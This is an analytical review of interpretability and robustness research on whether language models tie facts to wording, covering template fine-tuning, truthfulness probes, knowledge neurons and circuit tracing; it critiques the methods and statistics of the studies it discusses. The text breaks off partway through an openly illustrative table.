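The study's best-known example doesn't fit these results well. In *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, for MIT News, Zewe writes that a model might answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" and that models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense. But in the fine-tuning experiment, the Instruct models answered at most 27 percent of the disfluent prompts correctly. The 13B model got 13 percent of them right with the relation's own template and 24 percent with another relation's, which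 is the opposite of what reliance on templates predicts.

Models did often give the usual answer to the antonym prompts, with in-domain accuracy of at least 90 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that syntax can override meaning. But their antonym version of the country template is "[X] is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with [Y]". Lacking detachment from something roughly means being associated with it, so "lack" and "detachment" largely cancel out. At least for this relation, a model that gave the usual answer may not have ignored the meaning.

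The antonym version also keeps more of the original wording than the disfluent one. Of the nine words between subject and object in the country template, the antonym version keeps four ("is", "to", "a" and "with"). The synonym version also keeps four in their original places. The disfluent version, "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under", keeps only "to". The models may therefore have recognised a familiar frame of small words rather than a sequence of parts of speech.

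The paraphrases also suggest that particular words mattered. The paraphrase of the country template drops the sentence pattern but keeps the phrase "fundamental association". If the paraphrases for the other relations are similar, the 13B model scored far higher when a prompt kept only the words (84 percent) than when it kept only the template (13 percent). In the taxonomy, high antonym scores with low disfluent scores match neither a word–domain link nor a template–domain link.

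Low scores on disfluent prompts don't rule out a template link either, because a model may respond to nonsense with more nonsense. When the 7B model had to continue "Fuzzy toasters sing that Massachusetts cheerfully evaporates within", the expected answer was Boston, but the model wrote "days of its passage", which follows naturally from "evaporates within". A model could have linked the template to a relation and still miss the expected answer because the last few words suggest a different continuation.

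### Was the template a legitimate clue?

The neutral wording creates a more serious problem, because a reader told only that Catalonia has a fundamental association with something can't tell whether to answer Spain, Barcelona or Europe. During fine-tuning, the exact sentence used was the model's only clue to which answer was expected. The model had to learn a kind of code, in which one vague sentence meant the answer should be a country and another meant it should be the type of thing the subject was.

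Under that code, using another relation's template changes the question, but the test still scored the model against the original answer. When the 7B model was given Catalonia in the template for types of thing, it answered "province", which was marked wrong because the expected answer was Spain. For Tarn-et-Garonne, a French department named after two rivers, it answered "river" instead of France. "River" is false, but it is a type of thing, which is what this template had called for throughout training.

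*Learning the Wrong Lessons* prints a random sample of seven such errors. Three come from fluent prompts, and all three answers are the kind of thing the template's relation calls for. (The third answer is England, which the model gave for the United Kingdom under the country template, where the test expected London.) The other four come from disfluent prompts, and at most one of those answers fits the template's relation. Seven examples are too few for an estimate, but they suggest that the models were following the code on fluent prompts.

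This reading is an inference from the design and the sample errors. The researchers themselves attribute the fall to a spurious correlation. But a feature is spurious under Eisenstein's test only if changing it leaves the right answer the same. The template doesn't meet that test in this training data, because changing it changed the right answer.

The experiment still shows that a model can learn to associate a sentence with a relation from a fairly small dataset, and that the association persists when words are replaced with synonyms. To show that syntax overrides meaning, researchers would need prompts in which the two conflict. They could train a model on templates that name the relation in words, then ask for a country using the grammar that had always accompanied questions about genres during training. A reader would easily understand such a question, so a wrong answer would be a real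 failure.

### Testing models that are already trained

Researchers usually don't know how often each template appeared with each domain in a finished model's training data. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore used the model's answers to sort the prompts.

They take a set of inputs with known answers and put each one into every template in a set. They count a combination as in-domain if the model answers correctly and as cross-domain if it doesn't. For example, if a model answers France for Paris with templates 1, 2 and 4 but not with 3 and 5, those three are in-domain for that pair and the other two are cross-domain. They drop any pair that the model gets right with every template, because it has no cross-domain counterpart. Finally, they test the synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase versions of the remaining prompts and compare the in-domain and cross-domain results.

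The templates came from FlanV2, a collection of training data that combines many tasks with a fixed set of instruction wordings. One of these tasks, Sentiment140, is to label a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. E-SNLI is a natural language inference task with the same three labels as SNLI. The table gives in-domain accuracy, then cross-domain accuracy, in percent.

| Model and task | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
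|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, Sentiment140 | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 15 → 14 | 59 → 24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, Sentiment140 | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 83 → 56 | 50 → 67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Sentiment140 | 100 → 44 | 50 → 44 | 25 → 44 | 88 → 67 |
| GPT-4o, Sentiment140 | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 50 → 50 | 75 → 57 |
| OLMo-2-7B, E-SNLI | 61 → 46 | 35 → 29 | 33 → 31 | 48 → 43 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, E-SNLI | 84 → 81 | 53 → 53 | 60 → 56 | 72 → 73 |
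| GPT-4o-mini, E-SNLI | 53 → 22 | 58 → 41 | 63 → 50 | 16 → 6 |
| GPT-4o, E-SNLI | 44 → 21 | 89 → 72 | 89 → 74 | 33 → 21 |

OLMo and both GPT models did worse on cross-domain synonyms in both tasks. The same happened in a news summarisation test, where GPT-4o's accuracy on synonyms fell from 81 to 38 percent, and in a test of common sense, where it fell from 80 to 64 percent.

The researchers knew that OLMo-2-7B had been trained on these tasks but couldn't confirm this for the other models, so they call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative. If GPT-4o never saw the FlanV2 templates, it can't have linked them to the tasks during training. The researchers didn't test reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer. They also found that sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses a request.

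Some scores fit none of the explanations. On E-SNLI, GPT-4o got 89 percent of in-domain prompts right when the instruction was nonsense but 44 percent when it contained synonyms. If the model had linked templates to subject areas, it should have scored high in both conditions. The scoring method may explain part of the discrepancy. It searched the model's output for the correct label, so an answer that discussed several labels could be marked correct by accident.

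The GPT-4o and Llama 4 results also seem to come from very small groups of prompts. Llama 4's four in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of one sixth, and its four cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth. GPT-4o's scores on the same task fit groups of 16 and 14. If those sizes are right, its fall from 69 to 36 percent on synonyms was from 11 correct answers out of 16 to 5 out of 14. The 95 percent margin of error on that difference would be about 34 points, slightly more than the 33-point fall.

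### How sorting by correct answers creates a gap

Even with large groups, this way of sorting prompts would tend to produce a gap. The researchers defined the groups so that GPT-4o's accuracy on the exact prompts was 100 percent in-domain and 0 percent cross-domain. When they replaced some words with synonyms, the model got about a third of the in-domain prompts wrong and about a third of the cross-domain prompts right, so the gap shrank from 100 percentage points to 33.

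Part of the remaining gap may come from differences in difficulty. Suppose a model labels easy tweets correctly with 90 percent of wordings and hard tweets with 30 percent, regardless of the template. Suppose also that there are equal numbers of easy and hard tweets, and that the researchers use five templates. After they drop the tweets that the model gets right with all five, hard tweets make up about half of the in-domain prompts and seven-eighths of the cross-domain prompts. On synonyms, the model would then score about 61 percent in-domain and 38 percent cross-domain, a 23-point gap unrelated to syntax.

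These numbers are invented, so they don't show how much of the published gap comes from selection. Differences between templates would have the same effect, because replacing a few words with synonyms usually doesn't make an instruction much clearer or more confusing.

Looking only at prompts a model first got right can be misleading. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) added distracting information to logic problems. This changed 14.8 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6 percent from wrong to right, so its overall accuracy hardly moved. Keeping only the problems it solved at first would have hidden all of the gains.

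The fine-tuning experiment doesn't have this problem, because the researchers chose which template went with which relation before testing the models. OLMo's FlanV2 data is public, so they could also sort its prompts by which templates appeared with which tasks in training.

### Could the models have memorised the pairs?

Memorised pairs such as Paris and France can't alone explain the main results of the fine-tuning experiment. A model that had only memorised that pair would answer France whatever the rest of the sentence was, but accuracy fell with another relation's template and fell much further with most of the disfluent prompts.

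Memorisation may still explain some of the answers. Even with the wrong template, the models gave the original object for 40 to 51 percent of exact prompts. The training data contained only about two examples per subject, so for many subjects a model had learned just one or two objects. Some subjects also have the same object for two relations, such as people who were born and died in the same city.

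The Paris example can't separate the two explanations by itself, because either a memorised link between Paris and France or a link between the template and geography would produce the answer France to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" *Learning the Wrong Lessons* describes a better test, in which a question about Paris has the grammar of a geography question but asks about food. A model that answers France instead of, say, croissant could be following the grammar or repeating the name it associates most strongly with Paris. To find out which, researchers would also have to ask about the same food in another sentence pattern. Only a model that relies on grammar should then stop answering France.

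The sorting in the test for finished models makes memorisation harder to detect. The researchers drop every pair that a model gets right with all templates, which would include any pair it had memorised perfectly. They still suspect memorisation in Llama 4, whose E-SNLI scores hardly differed between the two groups.

Llama 4's synonym and paraphrase scores can't support that suspicion, because a model that understood the task would also do about equally well in both groups. Its 53 to 60 percent accuracy on antonym and disfluent prompts is better evidence, since guessing among three labels would give about 33 percent. But a capable model might recognise the task from the two sentences it has to compare and ignore an instruction that makes no sense.

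### Later evidence

The closest thing to a follow-up is *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which examined a specific question format in Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 whose fine-tuning data is public. About 250 examples in that data taught the model to reject false claims about inventions. In one, the question was when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer explained that he didn't. Tülu 3 then also rejected true claims in the same format. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it.

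To test the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of examples of rejecting false claims. The models rejected fewer true claims when the data contained fewer of these examples, or when it also contained true claims in the same format with correct answers. They still rejected more than 90 percent of the false claims in every case.

This is better evidence of a spurious correlation than the fine-tuning experiment with neutral templates, because the question about Franklin has a clear meaning and its format has no bearing on whether he invented the lightning rod. The result doesn't isolate grammar, however, because all the questions share the words "when did" and "invent" as well as a sentence structure. Another of their findings is clearly about vocabulary. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested computer code when a prompt used formal words such as "elucidate", and 85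 percent of that word's roughly 2,000 appearances in the training data came from one coding dataset.

Presentation can also affect accuracy by changing how a model works through a problem. Murray and colleagues restyled 1,500 logic questions to look like the data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training, with headings such as "Context:". Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter on average, and its accuracy dropped by 14 percent. It often gave a single word instead of working through the problem. Qwen2-7B, which hadn't had the same fine-tuning, barely changed.

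Similar failures occur in commercial models from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the question "Is 5+8=13?" with "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Murray and colleagues found such cases with an automated search that refines prompts until they cause failures, so its success rates don't measure how common the failures are in ordinary use. Small changes to the wording reduced the failure rates only slightly, which suggests the triggers were broader than particular phrases. The training data for these models isn't public, so the link between the failures and the data is a plausible guess.

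A very large model could link sentence templates to subject areas, because its activations contain information about the template. Acevedo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a short sentence's template from the activations of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and it was right 85 percent of the time. When they averaged the activations of other sentences with the same template and removed that component, the classifier's accuracy fell to 10 percent. They didn't test whether removing it changes the model's answers.

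Models can also rely too much on meaning and neglect grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested sentences with nested clauses, where a reader has to follow the structure to know who did what. Models did better on sentences describing plausible events than on ones with the same structure describing odd events, such as doctors delivering mail, and the gap grew with deeper nesting, reaching more than 25 points. The models were following familiar associations between words when closer attention to syntax would have helped.

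It is unclear whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to how a question is framed. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) compared versions of the same models with and without reasoning on ethical decisions. With reasoning, Grok 4.1 Fast was less sensitive in five of the seven areas for which both versions have scores, but in another its sensitivity score rose from 0 to 57 out of 100. These were ethical judgements rather than factual questions, and the two versions may also differ in training.

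## Are a model's internal representations of a fact tied to its wording?

A model's internal representations of a fact are partly tied to its wording. When researchers reword a fact, they often find that the model uses different neurons and signals. A classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes at each layer) is also less accurate at telling true statements from false ones when the text is unusual. But a model can process two wordings differently and still give the same answer, and some neurons respond to the same person or organisation under several names.

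### How BERT grouped its sentences

In their 2021 ParaRel study, Elazar and colleagues also recorded BERT's last-layer activations at the blank, where the model predicts the object. If these activations mainly represented the fact, two sentences about the capital of Wales should produce similar activations, even if their grammar differs.

On a two-dimensional map of the activations for capital cities, most sentences sat near others with the same wording pattern. A sentence about Wales was usually closer to a sentence about another country in the same words than to a differently worded sentence about Wales. To measure this, the researchers used a program to sort the activations into as many groups as there were patterns, and then into as many as there were subjects. The groups matched the patterns better than the subjects. Grouping by object gave a similar result.

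This grouping doesn't explain BERT's inconsistency. BERT-large was highly consistent on capital cities, the relation shown on the map. Across relations, the strength of the grouping was almost uncorrelated with consistency, except in one version of BERT-large, where the correlation was about 0.4. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the distance between two sets of activations mostly reflects features of the sentence that don't affect the answer. The activations at the blank consist of hundreds of numbers, and the choice of Cardiff may depend on only a few of them.

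### Reading truth from activations

Researchers look for the part of a model's activations that concerns facts by training truthfulness probes. These are small classifiers that learn to predict whether a statement is true from the model's activations for it. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used more than 2,000 probes to test whether probes still work when the text looks less like the model's training data.

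They studied ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. One of their four benchmarks, True-False, contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. For the other three, MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, they joined each question to a right or wrong answer.

A linear probe computed a weighted sum of the activations at the statement's final token, and a non-linear probe passed the same activations through a small neural network. The researchers tried several layers and kept the one that worked best on the original statements. To get the model's own judgement, known as P(True), they gave it six worked examples, asked whether a statement was (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and divided the probability of A by the combined probability of A and B.

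They scored all three methods by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The researchers then altered the statements by adding up to five typos, inserting stray punctuation as often as every five characters, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have." Negation reverses whether a statement is true, so they reversed the expected answer for negated statements.

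### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliar text

Haller and colleagues needed a common scale for these changes. Most of the models' training text isn't public, so they used perplexity. For a text u of N tokens, it is

PPL(u) = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)),

with the sum taken over all N tokens. This is the exponential of the average training loss per token. If a model gives every token in a statement a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20.

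OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could compare perplexity with how often six-token sequences from the statements appeared in that text. Versions of True-False with rarer sequences had higher perplexity (the correlation between frequency and perplexity was −0.69). Perplexity is therefore a reasonable stand-in for unfamiliarity, but it also rises when typos make a statement hard to understand.

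### Why the probes had to be retrained

Earlier researchers usually trained a probe on one set of statements and tested it on another. If the probe fails on the second set, the model may still represent truth well in those statements, and the probe may have learned a quirk of the first set.

Rewording alone can make a probe fail. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a linear measure of honesty in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. Its AUC was nearly 1 on the original wording of TruthfulQA questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on rewordings. Changing the sentence structure lowered the AUC about as much as changing the vocabulary. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), by contrast, probes trained to recognise correct answers reached 0.926 on reworded answers to unseen questions. Those rewordings were much milder, since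 they only added a phrase such as "Simply put" before the same answer.

Haller and colleagues avoided the problem by training a new probe on each altered version of the statements. They reasoned that if even this probe fails, true and false statements must be hard to separate in the model's activations for that kind of text. In earlier work, probes trained on ordinary statements had failed on negated ones, but the retrained probes did about as well on negated statements as on the originals. The activations therefore contained the information needed to separate true negated statements from false ones, but in a different form from the one the earlier probes had learned to detect.

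A retrained probe can succeed by finding a different pattern in the activations from the one the original probe used, so its success doesn't show that the model represents truth the same way across wordings. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the scores of one unchanged probe beside those of retrained ones.

### How far did the separation fall?

On the original True-False statements, two probes and the model's own judgement all reached an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line to each method's decline. The slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the probes and −0.64 for the model's own judgement, so the score for the model's own judgement fell fastest.

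The table gives slopes for some of the models. The first four columns of figures are for the non-linear probe.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU | P(True) on True-False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 | −0.54 |
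| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.19 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but they can't be standardised in the usual sense, because a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation and never goes below −1. Each slope also depends on how much perplexity rises, not only on how much AUC falls. If altering the text raises perplexity less for a larger model, the same fall in AUC gives a steeper slope.

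That may exaggerate the result for Llama 3.1 70B, whose slopes with the non-linear probe are about two to five times as steep as those of the 8B model. On True-False, the larger model's own judgement declined more slowly, with a slope of −0.37 compared with −0.64 for the 8B model. If the larger model could still judge the altered statements fairly well, the information was somewhere in the network and the probe missed it. This argument doesn't apply to TruthfulQA, where the larger model's own judgement declined slightly faster than the smaller model's.

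Gemma 3 is an exception to the claim that separation falls in every model, but a flat slope can also mean that the probe never worked. With the linear probe, Gemma 3 4B has a slope of 0.00 and a standard error of 0.00 on all four benchmarks, which suggests that the probe learned nothing from any version. The researchers also left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUC started at 0.59 and couldn't fall far.

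### The questions a model gets right

The decline could have come from facts that the models never knew. To check, Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in an ordinary multiple-choice test. The non-linear probe's AUC was higher on these questions, but separation fell at least as fast as it did on the full dataset. The slope was −0.67 compared with −0.53 on the full dataset for the probe, and −0.67 compared with −0.59 for the model's own judgement.

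The −0.53 and the table's −1.76 are for the same model and probe but come from different analyses. The −1.76 comes from the comparison of benchmarks, which used only 11 of MMLU's 57 topics, while the −0.53 is the full-dataset figure from the analysis of correct answers. Three of the 11 topics are high-school history subjects with very long questions and slopes of about −2. Averaging the published slopes for single topics gives −1.06 for those 11 and −0.79 for all 57, so the choice of topics explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

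Haller and colleagues also conclude from the topic results that more training text on a subject may do little for robustness. Topics with low perplexity, which the models had presumably seen more of, weren't more robust. Professional medicine had the lowest perplexity, at 5.0, and the steepest slope, at −2.25, while electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of only −0.20. But the probe's AUC for electrical engineering started at 0.64, compared with 0.77 for professional medicine, so it had less room to fall.

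### Does poor separation mean brittle knowledge?

Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow representations of knowledge, which probably contribute to their unstable benchmark scores. The experiments are good evidence that separation becomes harder when text is strange, but weaker evidence about ordinary rewording, because the researchers didn't test natural paraphrases. They explain that it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that preserve the meaning and are unusual enough.

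Of the changes tested, Yoda word order was the closest to a syntactic rephrasing. AUC fell roughly in line with the rise in perplexity, as it did for typos and stray punctuation. But hardly anyone writes this way, so the result doesn't show what happens when a sentence changes from one common English form to another, such as from "NBC originally aired Seinfeld" to "Seinfeld was originally aired by NBC".

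The probes also read only one position in the text. "The capital of France is Paris" ends with the answer, while "Paris, the capital of France is" ends with a verb. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Orgad and colleagues found that information about truth is concentrated in the answer's tokens. Moving the answer away from the end could therefore lower a probe's score even if the model represented the fact equally well. Probing the answer's tokens in both versions would help test this.

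Some of the alterations may also damage the meaning. A few typos in a short statement can make a name unrecognisable, so a reader could become unable to judge the statement without having lost any knowledge. Machine translation can also introduce errors. Translation lowered AUC more than other changes, even though it hardly raised perplexity. That could mean the models' knowledge is tied to English, or that some translated statements no longer had the same truth value. Human judgements of the altered statements would show how much of the decline comes from lost meaning.

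Even a perfect probe would only show that activations contain information about truth. To learn whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether its answer changes.

### The claim that particular neurons store a fact

Each layer of a language model such as BERT or GPT has two main parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The feed-forward network's intermediate units are called neurons.

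Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a few of these neurons express each fact. They searched for them in BERT-base with ParaRel's patterns. For each neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value w̄ in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability P of the correct answer responded along the way. In the continuous form, the neuron's score is

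Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα,

where α runs from 0, with the neuron switched off, to 1, with it at its normal activation.

A neuron with a high score might handle grammar instead of the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore kept only neurons that scored highly for most wordings of the same fact, starting from a threshold of 70 percent and adjusting it for each relation. This left about four neurons per fact. The filter is sensible if the aim is to find what the wordings share, but it discards any neuron that matters for only one wording, so the study can't show whether such neurons are common.

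Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average. Doubling their activation raised it by 31 percent. Making the same changes to a similar number of neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect.

The neurons also seemed to respond to more than co-occurrence. The neurons for Cao Yunding's birthplace were active on a sentence about the footballer being born in Shanghai, but not on one describing him as a "Shanghai Shenhua midfielder", which mentions the same city. This was one of a few examples chosen from the extremes, but on average the neurons were also more active on web sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object than on sentences found by searching for the subject alone.

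Setting a neuron to zero can make a model's answer worse even if the neuron stores nothing about the fact. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27 percent, and the effect carried over to rephrased questions. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activation for every question, so they supplied something the model needed in general and showed no sign of storing information about a specific capital such as Paris.

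*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further and argues that knowledge neurons direct information without storing it. In a replication on 20 prompts, Dai's method identified many of the same neurons regardless of the fact, and zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. The dispute remains open because the replication covered only one layer, and Dai and colleagues had found almost no overlap between the neurons for different relations.

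### Different neurons for different wordings

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, removed the filter and tested whether different wordings of a fact lead to the same neurons. They searched for neurons separately for each ParaRel wording in GPT-2, LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B. Each fact's score is the share of all the neurons found for it that appeared for more than one wording. For example, if three wordings lead to neurons {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 7}, two of the seven neurons appear more than once, so the score is 0.29.

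Most scores were very low. Chen and colleagues classified a fact as inconsistent if its score was below a threshold. In LLaMA 3 8B, they classified the same 77 percent of facts as inconsistent with each of three search methods, compared with 55 percent in LLaMA 2 7B and 42 percent in GPT-2. When they set the threshold another way, the figure was 70 percent for both LLaMA models. Even for facts classified as consistent, fewer than a fifth of LLaMA 3's neurons appeared for more than one wording.

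Low overlap by itself is correlational evidence, and some of it may be noise from the search. Feldhus and colleagues estimated this kind of noise for an LLM judge. When they reworded the judge's instructions and traced its internal components again, about 75 percent of the connections matched in one task. When they traced the original instructions on two halves of the data, only 65 to 70 percent matched. Rewording therefore changed the result no more than a new sample of data did, although these were rating tasks, not questions about facts.

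Chen and colleagues also erased the neurons found for one wording by setting the associated weights to zero, then tested that wording, the other wordings and unrelated facts. The table gives their results for LLaMA 3 8B. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better except in the last column, which shows how much the erasure raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Same wording | Other wordings | Unrelated facts intact | Rise in perplexity (%) |
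|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4 |
| Inconsistent | Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5 |
| Inconsistent | Those for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105 |
| Inconsistent | Those active across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9 |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording had almost no effect on the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for every wording did affect them, but it also damaged the model as a whole. Chen and colleagues conclude that neurons correspond to the query rather than the fact, which they call query localization. They propose that attention selects the neurons for each query. To support this, they weakened the strongest attention scores, which made the query's own neurons less active and the answer less probable but had little effect on other neurons.

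The last row of the table complicates this conclusion. For the same inconsistent facts, erasing neurons with high and steady scores across all the wordings affected the other wordings and did little damage elsewhere. So the wordings of these facts share some neurons that matter, and a search that starts from a single wording often misses them.

### Several routes to the same fact

A model can also have more than one way to reach a fact when the wording stays the same. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers have to process a name before a model can answer. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They ran the same sentence with Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and copied the activations at his name into some of the layers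 at the position of Merkel's name. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name.

Most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them. When the researchers searched deeper, they usually found another set of layers that was also enough. A model may use these deeper layers only when something blocks the usual ones.

Yavuz found similar redundancy among neurons when models answer questions that require two steps. For instance, to name the villain who is the uncle of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character usually made the three small models tested answer with the intermediate name. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two smaller groups with no neurons in common could each change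 it alone. The effects carried over to rephrased versions of the same question but were much weaker on other questions.

If one wording can have several sufficient sets of neurons, Chen's finding of different sets for two wordings doesn't prove that the model stored the fact twice. The two wordings may activate different parts of a redundant system. Behavioural tests of stored facts can help with the separate question of whether the model can answer from each wording.

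### One neuron under several names

The best evidence for a representation that doesn't depend on wording concerns the subject of a fact. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond strongly and steadily to one person, place or organisation, whatever the sentence says about it. They tested 200 well-known names in seven models and found the clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B. For 99 percent of the names, the most stable neuron was in the first six of that model's 28 layers.

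Researchers reversed the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama and multiplied it by three. The model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12 on their scale, while its recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The same kind of intervention selectively harmed recall for 131 of the 200 names tested.

The researchers then did the opposite: they replaced the name in a question with an X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and activated the neuron for the missing name. They used 109 questions for which the correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens when the name was present. With the right neuron activated, the correct answer was again in the top five for 63 percent of the questions, compared with 2 percent with a neuron for someone else. They chose the strength of the activation separately for each name, which makes the result somewhat optimistic.

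Most misspellings and variants of Obama's name led to the same neuron. Tests with the FBI and Paris found similar stability for acronyms and other languages. These interventions are stronger evidence than a map of activations, but their effects were weaker in the other six models, so they may not explain why Pythia's answers changed under aliases. The Obama neuron also represents the person and not the relation, so its stability doesn't guarantee that the model will treat "was born in" and "is native to" the same way.

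### How prompt structure changes the signals

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of sentence structure more closely. In their task, a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and has to supply "Mary". They varied the order of the two names and used 15 different wordings.

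For each prompt, the researchers traced which earlier components caused an attention head to focus on a particular word, and which signals those components sent. They calculated which signals would have to disappear for the head to stop attending to the word. Actually removing some of these signals from the model often affected its performance, so the traces are more than correlations. However, the comparison between prompts only describes how the traces differ.

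In GPT-2 Small, the traces fell into two groups according to the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they fell into more, smaller groups according to the wording. The components were often the same, but the signals between them changed. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 Small copies the right name to the output in both orders. When the right name came second in the opening clause, the head received a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the head received signals labelled as more general signs of repeated structure. These labels are only suggestive because a language model wrote them.

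The same held across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The languages shared many components, but some signals were specific to one language.

Paraphrases can also share connections inside the model. *Query Circuits* (2025) traced up to 500 connections for each of several paraphrases of one prompt in the same name task, and found 66 that appeared in every trace.

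Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the models answered correctly. GPT-2 therefore found the right name in both orders despite using different signals for each, much as BERT could group sentences by pattern and still give consistent answers. The models were also small, and the task requires no stored knowledge because the answer is in the prompt. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) suggests future work to connect specific kinds of paraphrase to circuits inside models. For facts, a researcher could take a question that a model answers correctly in one wording but not another, copy signals from the successful prompt into the other, and see whether the model then answers correctly.

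## Is the fact missing, or stored and hard to reach?

When the strongest models of 2025 got a fact wrong, they had usually stored it but couldn't reach it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded nearly all the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, but failed to recall many of them without first generating intermediate text ("thinking"). Many of these failures came from questions that reversed the fact. It is less clear how many came from ordinary rewording.

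### Two tests for the same fact

Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to distinguish missing facts from inaccessible ones. They started with 10,000 Wikipedia pages, since developers usually include Wikipedia in training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out names, dates and other items that a reader couldn't easily guess from the preceding text, and wrote questions about them. It then used Google Search to check that each question had only one right answer, and the researchers dropped a fact if any of its questions failed. This left 2,150 facts, with ten questions about each.

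Two of the ten questions test whether a model encodes the fact. One is the original passage, cut off just before the missing item, and the other is the same passage followed by a direct question. A model counts as encoding the fact if it answers either one correctly.

To count as knowing the fact, the model has to pass four questions that don't include the passage. Two are direct questions, whose answer is the item that comes later in the passage, and two are reverse questions, whose answer is the item that comes first. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other uses everyday language. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these and don't affect the classification.

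Calderon and colleagues put every question to 13 models eight times, and tested each model with and without thinking. A question's grade is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

which leaves out replies that are too vague to judge. A model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5.

### Sorting one fact

One of the facts is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The questions in this table paraphrase those in the benchmark, but the results are invented.

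| Question | Correct and incorrect, no thinking | Correct and incorrect, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Passage ending "along with bassist" | 7 and 1 | – |
| Passage, then a question about the bassist | 8 and 0 | – |
| Direct, source wording: which bassist formed the band? | 6 and 2 | 8 and 0 |
| Direct, everyday wording | 7 and 1 | 8 and 0 |
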